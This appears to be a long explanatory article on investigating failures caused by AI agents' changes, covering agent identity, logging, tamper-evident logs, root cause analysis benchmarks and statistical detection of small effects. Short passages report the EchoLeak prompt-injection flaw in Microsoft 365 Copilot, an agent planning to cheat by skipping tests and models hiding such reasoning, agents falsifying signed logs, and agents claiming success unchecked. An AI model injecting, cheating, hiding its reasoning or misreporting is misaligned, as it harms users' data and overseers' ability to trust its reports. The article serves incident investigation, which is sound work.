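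Permission can also change during a task. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then halves the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to a purchase above the new limit. An investigator needs to know what the limit was at the time of purchase and when the agent last checked it.

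NIST's main project on this is at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a demonstration of how companies could tell agents from people, link agents to the users they act for and log each agent's actions under its own identity. The proposal covers agents inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a November conference session, reported that the paper drew over 600 formal responses and still called the project "planned". Meanwhile, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from misuse, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October with principles for designing agent identity systems.

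It is debatable how much new technology this needs. Reid and colleagues say that mature standards can already close the gaps inside a single organisation. A working group of the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that the infrastructure is still maturing and provides less detail than people expect. Both views are plausible, since a standard can exist for years before companies use it properly. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, the US government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies.

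### What investigators need to see

Knowing which agent acted still leaves the question of why it acted as it did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and ask which records could confirm them. A cause may lie in how developers built the agent, for instance in its training or standing instructions. It may lie in the circumstances, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious text. Or the agent may have made what they call a cognitive error, an observable mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. To tell these apart, they recommend that companies keep:

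- **Activity logs**, with the inputs and outputs of every component, including prompts, retrieved material, reasoning and tool calls.
- **System documentation and access**, including the exact model version, recent changes and settings such as the random seed. In severe cases investigators may also need access to the model itself, to reconstruct the incident.
- **Tool information**, including how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

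Logging every component matters because the model may never receive what a tool returned. Suppose the configuration tool returned a warning about database load, but the harness cut off everything after the first line, including the warning. An engineer who read only the tool's log would think the agent had ignored the warning. They would have to compare that log with the model's input to see that the warning never arrived.

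Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Attackers could extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot may have failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The public advisories left out the information that could show which of these happened.

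Their list covers the agent and its tools thoroughly, but the shop would also need records of Friday's traffic and of how long checkout's queries waited, because even a perfect record of Monday's run would not include them.

### When the records don't identify one cause

Reid and colleagues describe three reasons it can be hard to attribute a failure. The record may be incomplete or scattered, for example because Monday's transcript has expired. The record may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify. For example, one agent might summarise the complaints as "prices must update within five minutes", another might propose shortening the expiry time, and a third might make the change. Every step would be in the transcripts, and all three might pass the but-for test. Finally, there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions, as with the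 forty agents that each added a little load.

They treat broken records and unidentifiable steps as problems that better record-keeping would solve. That seems right for an expired transcript but optimistic for the three agents. Choosing among steps that were all necessary requires a view of what each agent was supposed to do, and Du and Chen's Audita judges that question of duty separately.

Where no step was decisive, Reid and colleagues conclude that the harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together. They suggest deciding in advance who, such as a system's owner, will answer for the outcome. Records can still help if the shop estimates the load each change adds and keeps a running total, because somebody can then notice that forty small changes have used up 20 points of capacity.

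### Tamper-evident logs

An agent with permission to edit settings may also be able to edit logs, and so may an engineer who wants to avoid blame. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable but doesn't prevent them.

One method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on both the new entry and the previous fingerprint. As a toy version, multiply the previous fingerprint by three, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. Suppose a log contains the entries 60, 5 and 20, and someone later changes the 5 to 30:

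| Original entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 |
| 20 | 75 | 50 |

Anyone who noted the final 75 can tell that the log has changed. This toy hash is easy to cheat, since replacing the 5 with 105 also gives 85. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have so many possible fingerprints that finding a match like this is impractical. But a person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it, so the shop must keep copies of the latest fingerprint somewhere that person can't reach.

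To check an early entry against a chain's final fingerprint, you have to go through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this faster by combining fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one is left. With four entries, you can check the second using the fingerprint of the first, the combined fingerprint of the third and fourth, and the final one. With a million entries, you need about 20 fingerprints besides the final one. The shop could use this to prove to a payment company that one entry belongs to its log without handing over the other 999,999.

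A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. As Reid and colleagues note, a company's signature on a record proves only that the company vouched for the record, not that the action happened. An agent with access to the key could sign a false entry, and a hash chain would then preserve it. Signatures and hashes also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. It helps if the tool writes its own log somewhere the agent can't access, so that engineers can compare it with the transcript. Booth and colleagues' paper still lists tamper-proof logging of agents' actions and intent as an open question.

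### The agent's own account

A transcript may include the model's written reasoning from before it acted, which can be very informative. Ezell and colleagues mention an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents planned in its reasoning to cheat by skipping tests. But they cite research showing that such reasoning doesn't always match the process that led to the action, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

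The reasoning is therefore better evidence of what information the agent had than of what it lacked. If Monday's reasoning mentions Friday's sale, the agent had information about the sale when it changed the cache. But the agent may have read the calendar and used it even if the reasoning doesn't mention the sale. Claims about actions are easier to check. If the agent wrote that it had tested the database load, there should be a matching tool call.

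An explanation that engineers request after the outage deserves less weight. Unless the agent saved something else on Monday, the model answering on Friday has only the transcript and interprets it much as an engineer would. Its answer may be a good hypothesis, but the engineers should test it like any other.

### How long to keep the records

Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store no data by default. The shop's four-day delay is well within the 30-day period. But corrupted data can take months to cause noticeable problems, and by then the transcript may be gone unless the operator kept its own copy.

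Keeping all records indefinitely would create other risks, because transcripts can contain customers' details, passwords and trade secrets, and a large store of them is attractive to thieves. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation requires. They also suggest a longer period from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when agents make purchases. Incident reports could contain redacted versions of the logs. This is a reasonable compromise when somebody notices the harm soon or the risk is obvious in advance, but a change to a cache setting would probably not have qualified for the longer period.

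Privacy can also conflict with tamper evidence, because deleting a customer's details from a hash chain breaks the chain. The shop can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain, so that it can later delete the text without breaking the chain. Mixing random characters into the text before hashing it prevents anyone from recovering a short text by guessing.

To trace delayed harm, it would make sense to keep a short record of each change while it remains in force and for some months afterwards. The record could contain the old and new values, the time, the agent's run, the person it acted for and a fingerprint of the transcript. At one kilobyte per change and a hundred changes a day, two years of records would take 73 megabytes. A kilobyte for every database query, at 80 queries a second, would take about 5 terabytes over the same period. Once the transcript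 is gone, the short record can't show why the agent chose five minutes, but engineers could still find the change, see which run made it and test whether it made a difference.

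## How do engineers trace a failure back to one change?

Even if the shop has kept all these records, an engineer on Friday evening still has to work out which of the week's changes, if any, broke checkout. Engineers usually first establish when the trouble began, then list what changed before it, follow the failing service's dependencies, compare the parts that failed with the parts that didn't, and finally undo the suspected change to see whether the trouble stops. In a serious outage, they often undo the latest change first and investigate afterwards, because customers are waiting.

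Skipping steps in a diagnosis leads to wrong answers. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 154 failed diagnoses by an AI agent that ran on one of two language models. In 52% of the failures with the weaker model, Qwen, the agent never compared the incident with an earlier healthy period. In 68% it claimed that one service had harmed another without checking the calls between them, and in 25% it didn't check whether similar services had the same symptom. With the stronger model, Claude Sonnet, the figures were 26%, 54% and 2%.

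### When did the trouble begin?

The answer depends on what the engineer measures. Checkout's errors began on Friday, about a minute after 18:00. But when the engineer traces checkout's slow queries to the database, the week's load graph shows an earlier jump, from 60% to 80% on Monday at 10:00.

The earliest anomaly may not be the cause of a failure, because an unrelated blip can easily come first. The order of events can also be unclear. If a system records its measurements once a minute, engineers can't tell which of two events ten seconds apart came first. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) gave a language-model investigator a procedure that included a rule favouring the earliest anomaly. When they deleted that rule, the investigator solved a net eight more cases, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

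### What a match in time is worth

Once engineers know when a failure began, they look for changes made shortly before it, a method known as change correlation. This works well in a company that changes something twice a week, but in a busy company so many unrelated changes happen just before the failure that it is hard to tell which one caused it.

Suppose a company makes 300 changes a day, of which agents make 180, or 7.5 an hour. If the changes arrive at random, the chance that no agent made one in a given hour is e^−7.5, or about 0.06%. So there is a 99.9% chance that an agent changed something in any given hour, whether or not anything broke. Finding an agent's change in the hour before a failure therefore doesn't show that the change caused it.

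The engineer can narrow the search to changes that touch the failing service's dependencies. If 2% of the agents' changes do, such changes occur at a rate of 0.15 an hour, and the chance of at least one in the hour before a given moment is 1 − e^−0.15, or 14%. If an agent's change caused the failure within the hour, the engineer is certain to find such a change, and otherwise the chance is 14%. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds that an agent's change was responsible by 1/0.14, or about seven. If past incidents suggest that one failure in five has such a cause, the odds rise from 1:4 to 7:4, a probability of 64%.

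A match raises the odds that an agent is responsible by a factor of seven at most. The factor is smaller if the harmful change sometimes takes longer than an hour to do damage, because a match is then not certain even when an agent is responsible. It is also smaller if changes bunch together. If the agents make all 180 changes in an eight-hour working day, the chance of a coincidental match during those hours is 36%, and the factor is below three.

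A long delay does far more damage, because the engineer has to look further back:

| How far back the engineer looks | Expected agent changes to dependencies | Chance of at least one by coincidence | Most a match can multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.0125 | 1.2% | 80 |
| 1 hour | 0.15 | 14% | 7.2 |
| 4 hours | 0.6 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 1 day | 3.6 | 97% | 1.03 |
| 4 days | 14.4 | over 99.99% | 1.00 |

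If a failure appears four days after the change that caused it, the engineer should expect about 14 candidate changes, and the timing gives no reason to suspect any agent.

The five-minute row suggests matching the cache change to the jump in database load, which came moments later, rather than to the checkout failure, which came four days later. Starting from the same odds of 1 to 4, a match within five minutes gives odds of 20 to 1, or 95%, that the change raised the load. To connect the load to Friday's failure, the engineer needs the separate calculation that a 30% rise in traffic takes the load from 80% to 104%. The engineer also needs a reason for looking at that graph, such as checkout's dependence on the database, because anyone who searches 500 graphs for a step near some change will find one.

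The same company should compare its incident statistics with the share of changes that agents make, which is 60%. If it traces 20 failures to particular changes and agents made 12 of them, an agent's change is as likely to cause a failure as a person's.

### Comparing what failed with what didn't

Following the shop's dependencies takes the engineer from checkout to the database in one step. The next step is harder because the database didn't call anything that failed. The engineer has to follow the dependencies in the opposite direction, checking which other services query the database and whether any of them now sends more queries than before.

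Comparisons can then provide much of the evidence that the but-for test requires. Suppose the shop also runs a German site and a French site, each with its own database. The German site held the same sale with the old expiry time, ran at 78% and stayed up. The French site had the new expiry time but no sale, and stayed up at 80%. These are the two combinations that the engineer needs but could not observe on the main site. However, nobody assigned the settings at random, and the German site may differ in other ways, such as having a newer database.

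### Releasing a change to a few servers first

Engineers can set up a better comparison before a failure happens. In a staged release, often called a canary release, they apply a change to a small share of servers and leave a similar group unchanged. They compare the two groups for a while and extend the change to more servers only if the changed ones do well.

Engineers need a comparison group of servers without the update because other conditions change during the release. Suppose errors on the updated servers rise from 0.2% to 0.5% between 09:00 and 10:00, while errors on the other servers rise from 0.2% to 0.4% as the morning traffic arrives. The release then accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of the increase. The groups should be alike in everything except the update. A freshly started program is often slow until its cache fills, so engineers who restart the updated servers should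 restart the comparison group too.

A staged release can still miss indirect harm. Suppose ten servers produce the shop's product pages, each with its own cache, and the agent shortens the expiry time on one of them. Database load rises from 60% to 62%, and by the queueing formula the mean response time rises from 25 ms to about 26 ms. But queries from all ten servers share one queue, so they all slow down equally, and comparing the changed server with the other nine will show no difference in database response time, however long the test runs.

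Engineers can test a change on one server and compare the number of queries it sends with the number unchanged servers send. If one changed server adds two points of load to the database, ten will add twenty, so an engineer can work out before a sale that it would push the database past its limit. The test has to measure the route by which the harm would spread, so somebody must have thought of that route beforehand. It also has to run long enough, or at least allow for the busiest hour. Even a company that stages every code release may let people and agents apply settings everywhere at once.

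### Undoing the change

Rolling back, or restoring the previous version, resembles the but-for test in practice. Recovery is good evidence that the change caused the failure if it comes as quickly as the suspected mechanism predicts, and only where engineers undid the change. The evidence is stronger if the failure returns when they reapply it. If the service would switch between working and failing by itself in one interval out of ten, the chance that it would do so at all three moments (the original change, the rollback and the reapplication) is about one in a thousand. Few companies would break checkout again to test this, but they can reapply the change to a copy of the system and run recorded traffic against it.

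A single rollback is weaker evidence that the change caused the problem, because many problems clear up on their own. Engineers also tend to act when things are at their worst, so some improvement is likely whatever they do. If 40% of similar slowdowns clear within half an hour, then recovery within half an hour of a rollback multiplies the odds that the change was the cause by at most 2.5 (1/0.4).

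Rolling back a change also restarts the program, and the restart alone may make the problem go away. Suppose a memory leak fills a service's servers every three days. When engineers restore last week's version, the servers start with empty memory and work normally, but they would have done the same if restarted with this week's version. To separate the two explanations, engineers can roll back half the servers and only restart the other half. Both halves will be healthy on the first day. If the new version introduced the leak, only the servers still running it will fail again around the third day, so the test has to run for as long as the failure originally took to appear.

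The opposite error is to rule out a change as the cause because undoing it didn't help. If retries are sustaining the shop's overload, as in a metastable failure, engineers have to stop the retries and let the backlog clear before they can learn anything from going back to 60 minutes. A rollback also can't repair data that a bad change has already corrupted.

A release may contain many changes, so a successful rollback doesn't show which one caused the failure. Engineers can reapply half the changes, see whether the failure returns, and keep halving the suspect group. Forty changes take at most six rounds if one change is enough to cause the failure, but the method can mislead if two changes do harm only in combination.

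*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at a large cloud provider that shows how a repair can test a diagnosis. After an alert linked to a change, an engineer saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and concluded that the database was closing connections. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. Further investigation found a container, an isolated running program, whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%. After a restart, all services recovered.

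Because the repair failed, the database was probably not the cause. The restart was good evidence that something in the container's running state was sustaining the problem. Huang and colleagues call the processor saturation the true root cause, but something must have raised the program's processor use from 1.6% to 98%. If an agent had changed that program's settings, the restart might have removed the symptom and left the changed setting in place.

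### Automating the search

Root cause analysis is the search for the fault or change that a failure spread from. Researchers have tried to automate it, mostly with methods that rank services or other components by how likely each is to be the source.

**Ranking by anomaly** measures how far each metric has moved from normal. The usual score is z = (x − m) / s, where x is the current value, m the normal mean and s the normal standard deviation. If checkout's error rate is normally 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and jumps to 50%, its z is about 1,000. If database load rises from its normal 80% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, its z is only 10. Checkout ranks first even though it didn't cause the failure. The cache's expiry time scores zero because it hasn't changed since Monday.

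**Search over a dependency graph** starts at the alarm and follows calls to other services that look unhealthy. Some methods use a random walk that moves more often to more abnormal neighbours, then identify the service it visits most as the suspected cause. The search would get from checkout to the database, but it would also have to follow calls backwards to reach the product pages.

**Causal discovery** tries to infer from the metrics which ones affect which others. Suppose traffic, database load and checkout delay all rise together. If traffic adds nothing to a prediction of checkout delay once the load is known, the method removes the direct link between traffic and delay. This leaves a chain from traffic through load to delay, and timing or further tests may show the direction of each link. The method needs plenty of data. With 100 metrics there are 4,950 pairs, and a test with a 5%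 false alarm rate would link about 250 of them even if no two metrics were related. Gopal and Krishnan tested four causal discovery methods on windows of roughly 30 samples per metric, and the four did worse than a rule that picked the largest anomalies.

*Root Cause Analysis for Microservice System based on Causal Inference* (2024) tested a much larger set of methods and found similar results. No method was best in every case, and many did little or no better than random selection.

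**Language-model investigators** read the telemetry, form a hypothesis and query for more data. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of method on the same staged failure, in which a shop's cart service could no longer connect to its inventory service. The cart service's error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%. The inventory service logged no errors because it had stopped receiving calls.

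Two anomaly rankers counted only increases, so the inventory service's collapsing request count ranked second to last among 373 metrics. An agent that had to follow the chain of calls stopped at the cart service because there were no further calls to inspect. Another agent had to follow a written procedure that didn't include reading logs, and it also identified cart as the cause. A language model that could write its own database queries found 1,291 log lines in which inventory's address refused cart's connections. It confirmed that inventory's traffic had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and identified inventory as the cause.

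### How accurate are the automated methods?

*RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of 735 failures in three demonstration systems. The researchers ran each system normally, injected a fault into one service and recorded what followed. The faults are of 11 types, from overloaded processors to a missing function call. On six of these types in the largest system, the method TraceRCA ranked the faulty service first in 66% of cases, while CIRCA, which is based on causal inference, did so in 32%.

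Such scores can make a method look better than it is. Buljić (2026), in *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, notes that the faults in RCAEval's first dataset always hit the same five services in each system. A program given those names and no telemetry had the faulty service in its top five 99.7% of the time. Buljić also compared two neural networks that were identical except that only one used the dependency graph. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network with the graph scored 0.867 and the one without it scored 0.862. Picking the service with the largest deviation scored 0.797. On systems that the networks had not been trained on, this simpler method still scored 0.797, while the network with the graph fell to 0.613.

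Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, found much the same across four public benchmarks. A simple rule that blamed the service with the most alerts matched or beat complex methods on most of the datasets, because the broken service usually had the most obvious symptoms. The researchers then built RCABench, a harder benchmark with 1,430 failures in a system of 50 services. Eleven leading methods averaged 21% on it, and the best reached 37%.

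OpenRCA, which Gopal and Krishnan used, contains 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online marketplace. The investigator gets a half-hour window and has to name some combination of the faulty component, the reason it failed and the time the failure began, to within a minute. An answer counts as fully correct only if every requested item is right.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests how well AI agents find the root causes of incidents, using 59 snapshots from Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. An answer scores zero if it misses any root cause, and naming wrong components lowers the score. An agent that names the right cause and one wrong component gets 50%. At the launch in May, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%.

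Scores have risen quickly. These are among the highest that researchers reported in 2026:

| Benchmark | Score | Method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAEval | 68% | A method without a dependency graph | Buljić |
| OpenRCA | 46.1% | Codex, a general coding agent, with GLM-5.2 | Huang and colleagues |
| RCABench (500 cases) | 90.0% | ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lu and colleagues |
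| ITBench-AA | 56.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* |
| RCAtlas (90 cases from eight sources) | 88.9% | Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | Bi and colleagues |

The scoring rules differ too much for comparisons between rows, but within each study, general agents with few restrictions tended to beat agents designed for the job. On RCAtlas, Bi and colleagues averaged results over three mid-priced models. Simple set-ups that let the model decide how to investigate scored 65 to 77%, compared with 16 to 53% for published diagnostic agents and 6 to 39% for methods without a language model. Knowledge of the particular system still helps. Huang and colleagues raised the average score across RCAEval and OpenRCA from 36.1% to 59.0% by adding a layer that learned from earlier diagnoses.

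A single run may not show reliably how well a method works. Codex with a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three attempts at the same 90 cases. The agents may also be overconfident. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, reviewed 310 attempts at ITBench tasks and found that agents often declared success without checking it.

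An agent can also name the right service without fully explaining how the fault spread. When Lu and colleagues' best agent named the right service, its explanation scored only 0.67 out of 1 for links between services. They also report that, on a newer version of OpenRCA, agents named a correct service 76% of the time but traced a verified path from it to the symptom only 61.5% of the time. Anyone who wants to attribute a distant failure to an agent's change needs that path.

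### Slow faults and agents' changes

These benchmarks provide little evidence about a case like the shop's, largely because of sensible design choices. OpenRCA supplies the right half hour to search. Fang and colleagues kept only the 1,430 of 9,152 injected faults that visibly affected users. Bi and colleagues excluded cases where the fault started late in the marked period or the time beforehand wasn't clean. Without such rules, the right answer would be hard to determine, but they filter out faults that build up slowly or lie dormant.

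The faults in the five benchmarks come from injection tools, competition organisers and staged drills. Some resemble mistakes an agent could make. For example, RCAEval includes 90 failures from faulty code, such as a wrong parameter, and one ITBench-AA task involves a network rule that blocks a shop's front end. The investigator has to name a faulty component, but none of the benchmarks scores whether the investigator can find the change that introduced the fault among hundreds of harmless ones, or tell whether an agent made that change.

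If the shop's engineer gave one of these investigators the telemetry from 17:30 to 18:30 on Friday, the half hour before the sale would serve as the healthy baseline, even though database load was already 80% then. The expiry time was 5 minutes for the whole hour, so it would not stand out, and the sale would look like the obvious change. Even a perfect reasoner could miss the agent's edit with only that data. The extra 20 points of load would be plain if the baseline were the previous Friday's telemetry.

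## How can a small or gradual effect be measured?

An engineer who compares the right weeks can easily see an extra 20 points of database load, but other harmful changes are not obvious on any graph. Suppose an agent at a payment company cuts the time the payment service waits for a customer's bank to respond from three seconds to two. Some slow payments that used to succeed now fail, and the service's error rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. At 100 requests a second, that is 8,640 extra failed payments a day. But nobody looking at the graph will notice the rise if the error rate normally varies between 0.9% and 1.2%.

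To measure the effect, the company has to estimate what its error rate would have been with the old timeout. This is easiest if engineers set up a comparison before the change goes live.

### Keeping the old setting for some requests

In a randomised holdout, the company keeps the old timeout for a random share of requests and compares their error rate with that of the rest. Because the choice is random, the two groups differ only by chance in their customers, banks and times of day. A holdout is similar to a staged release, but the comparison can continue for weeks after all other requests have the new timeout.

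The number of requests needed depends on how large a gap luck could produce. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂ and each group has n requests, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, so the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. This requires the true gap to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in total. Setting 2.80 standard errors equal to 0.1 percentage points gives n ≈ 163,000. The holdout would then have about 1,630 errors and the other group about 1,790.

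At 100 requests a second, split equally, the test takes 54 minutes. If the company holds back 5% of requests, the test takes about four and a half hours, because errors accumulate slowly in the smaller group. A service that gets one request a minute would need over seven months, even with an equal split.

A test with 80% power still misses one in five real effects of the size it was designed to detect, so a negative result doesn't show that the agent caused no harm. Testing many changes also produces false findings. If agents make 180 harmless changes a day and engineers test each one at the 5% level, they should expect nine false findings a day.

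The calculation assumes that requests fail independently. If a program retries instantly and failures come in bursts of ten, each burst carries about as much information as a single error, so the test needs about ten times as many requests. The company can avoid this by counting payments instead of attempts.

### When the comparison group suffers too

A holdout is also accurate only if the new timeout doesn't affect the requests that don't get it. This is often untrue when systems share infrastructure, as the shop's ten servers shared one database. Suppose customers whose payments fail try again, and their extra attempts slow down a database that both groups use. If every request gets the new timeout, the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, with 0.05 coming directly from the timeout and 0.05 from the slower database. If only half the requests get it, the slower database adds 0.025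 points to both groups. The error rate is then 1.075% with the new timeout and 1.025% without it, so the test shows a difference of 0.05 points, half the true effect.

The change can also look worse than it is, because giving up on slow banks sooner may free connections that the holdout can use and so lower the holdout's error rate below 1.0%.

One remedy is to randomise whole regions that have their own databases, but there are few regions. With six, there are 20 ways to choose which three get the new timeout. Even if all three do worse than every other region, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 20, however many requests each region handles.

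With **alternating periods**, the traffic isn't split. The whole service uses the old timeout in some hours and the new one in others, in random order so that neither always gets the evening rush. This assumes that one period's effects don't carry over into the next, but queues, caches and retries can easily make them do so. Suppose the company switches every hour, and the harm builds up steadily over the first 15 minutes and clears at the same rate after the switch back. The new timeout then looks 0.0125 points better than it is and the old one 0.0125 points worse, so the measured effect is 0.075 points instead of 0.1. Discarding the first 15 minutes after each switch fixes this but loses a quarter of the data. A fault that takes three days to build up would need periods of several weeks.

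**Staggered introduction** suits a change that the company intends to keep. Regions get the new timeout on different dates, in random order, and engineers compare each region that has switched with those that haven't. The switched regions must not affect the ones still waiting, so a shared database causes the same problem as in a holdout. If the effect grows over time, comparing a newly switched region with one that switched earlier can hide the effect. For example, if errors rise by 0.05 points in every week after a switch, both regions will get worse by 0.05 points that week, and the comparison will show no effect.

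### If the change is already live

Often nobody planned a comparison before the agent changed the setting, so an investigator has to find one afterward. Suppose the French service got the new timeout and the German one didn't. Over the same week, the French error rate rose from 1.0% to 1.3% and the German rate rose from 0.8% to 1.0%. **Difference-in-differences** subtracts the German rise of 0.2 percentage points from the French rise of 0.3 and attributes the remaining 0.1 to the timeout.

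The two services can have different error rates, but the method assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the new timeout. Engineers can check whether the rates moved together in earlier weeks, although that doesn't prove they would have continued to. If problems in the French service raise the German error rate by 0.04 points through a shared database, the estimate falls from 0.1 to 0.06.

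If the timeout changed in every region at once, engineers can use an **interrupted time series**, which projects the service's past trend forward and compares it with what happened. This method has no comparison group that the change could contaminate. But it assumes that nothing else affected the service at the same time, which is a strong assumption in a company that makes hundreds of changes a day. If another team updated a database that day, the method would also attribute any harm from that update to the timeout.

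A **synthetic control** combines several comparison series to give a better prediction than any one of them alone. If the French error rate used to follow a mixture of 70% Germany and 30% Spain, the same mixture can estimate what the French rate would have been afterwards without the change. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, extend the idea with a model that also learns trends and seasonal patterns. The model estimates the effect at each point in time, with an uncertainty range that widens with time since the change.

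One test of the method used an advertising campaign that ran in 95 of 190 areas of the United States, chosen at random. A conventional analysis of the experiment estimated that the campaign produced 84,700 extra clicks. The method estimated 88,400 when it used the areas without ads as controls, and 85,900 when it instead used only web searches related to the advertiser's industry.

This agreement is impressive, but the campaign raised clicks by over 20%, and the model's estimate had a range of 13% to 30%. With a range that wide, the rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, a relative increase of 10%, would be barely distinguishable from zero. In the researchers' simulations, the model failed to detect an effect of 1% about 90% of the time.

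The synthetic control also needs comparison series that the change didn't affect. Brodersen and colleagues warn that if an American campaign spills over into Canada, using Canada as a control makes the effect look too small. Industry searches worked well as controls in their study partly because one advertiser is unlikely to affect searches across a whole industry. The payment company could use the banks' own outage records, which its timeout can't influence, instead of data from another service on the same database.

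### Watching for a change as it happens

A company that wants an alarm when an error rate rises has to keep checking that rate. Repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level every hour would soon produce a false alarm. Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitoring instead keeps a running score of the evidence that the rate has risen.

Each request changes the score by the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the request's outcome at a 1.1% error rate divided by its probability at a 1.0% error rate. A failure adds ln(1.1/1.0), or 0.0953, and a success subtracts 0.00101, so one failure outweighs about 94 successes. At an error rate of 1.0%, there are 99 successes for every failure, so the score tends to fall. At 1.1%, there are about 90, so it tends to rise. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen threshold. The score never goes below zero, because a long healthy period could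 otherwise push it so low that a later alarm would be delayed.

A lower alarm threshold detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, simulate measurements whose average shifts by a tenth of their standard deviation after the 500th, too little to see in a plot. A threshold of 2 detected the shift after 60 more measurements, but a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at the 112th measurement. They point out that 60 measurements take two months at one a day but only one second at 60 a second.

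Once the error rate is 1.1%, each request adds an average of D = 0.011 × 0.0953 − 0.989 × 0.00101, or about 0.000049. Statisticians call D the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it measures how much evidence one observation provides. If the company will accept one false alarm per γ requests, a threshold of ln γ is high enough to guarantee that, and the score takes about

ln γ / D

requests to reach it. With one false alarm per ten million requests, ln γ is 16.1 and the delay is roughly 330,000 requests.

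| Error rate after the change | Requests until the alarm | At 100 a second | At one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 330,000 | 55 minutes | 7.5 months |
| 1.05% | 1.3 million | 3.6 hours | 2.5 years |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it, because there are half as many extra failures and each failure provides only about half as much evidence.

No method can detect a change much faster than CUSUM when false alarms must be very rare. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed simple rules that are optimal in this limit. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, he judged each method by its worst-case average delay and showed that ln γ / D is the shortest achievable delay as γ grows. In 1986, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard at any false alarm rate.

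With an effect this small, the formula is accurate only when false alarms are rarer than one per ten million requests. A threshold of 16.1 would produce far fewer false alarms than the company allowed. By a closer approximation, a threshold of about 6.2 would meet the company's limit and cut the delay to about 106,000 requests, or 18 minutes at 100 requests a second. Detection in the slow service would still take two and a half months.

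Better measurements can help far more than a better threshold. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to a signal that detects when a language model starts making things up. That signal provides about 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or part of a word), so at one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical delay is 1.3 tokens. A payment's success or failure provides about 70,000 times less evidence. The company would learn more per request by monitoring only timeouts, since the agent's change can't have affected payments that banks declined for lack of funds.

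The standard theory of CUSUM assumes independent observations and known error rates before and after the change. If the error rate rises to 1.2% every evening anyway, the CUSUM score will climb every evening. Engineers can correct for this by using a forecast or a holdout as the baseline. They would also need a comparison to show that the agent was responsible, because CUSUM only detects that the error rate has risen.

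A monitor can miss a gradual effect if its baseline moves with the effect. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.001 points a day for a hundred days, which adds up to the same 0.1 points. Detecting the rise from one day to the next would take about 1.6 billion requests a day, and the payment service gets 8.6 million. A monitor that compares each day with the day before would therefore raise an alarm barely more often than if nothing had changed. Engineers need to keep a baseline from before the agent's change and continue comparing against it.

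### Did the change cause this particular failure?

Suppose the company has measured the rise beyond reasonable doubt, and a customer whose payment failed asks whether the new timeout was to blame. The company needs the probability of necessity, here the probability that this failed payment would have succeeded with the old timeout. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that under two assumptions it equals

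(error rate with the change − error rate without it) / error rate with the change

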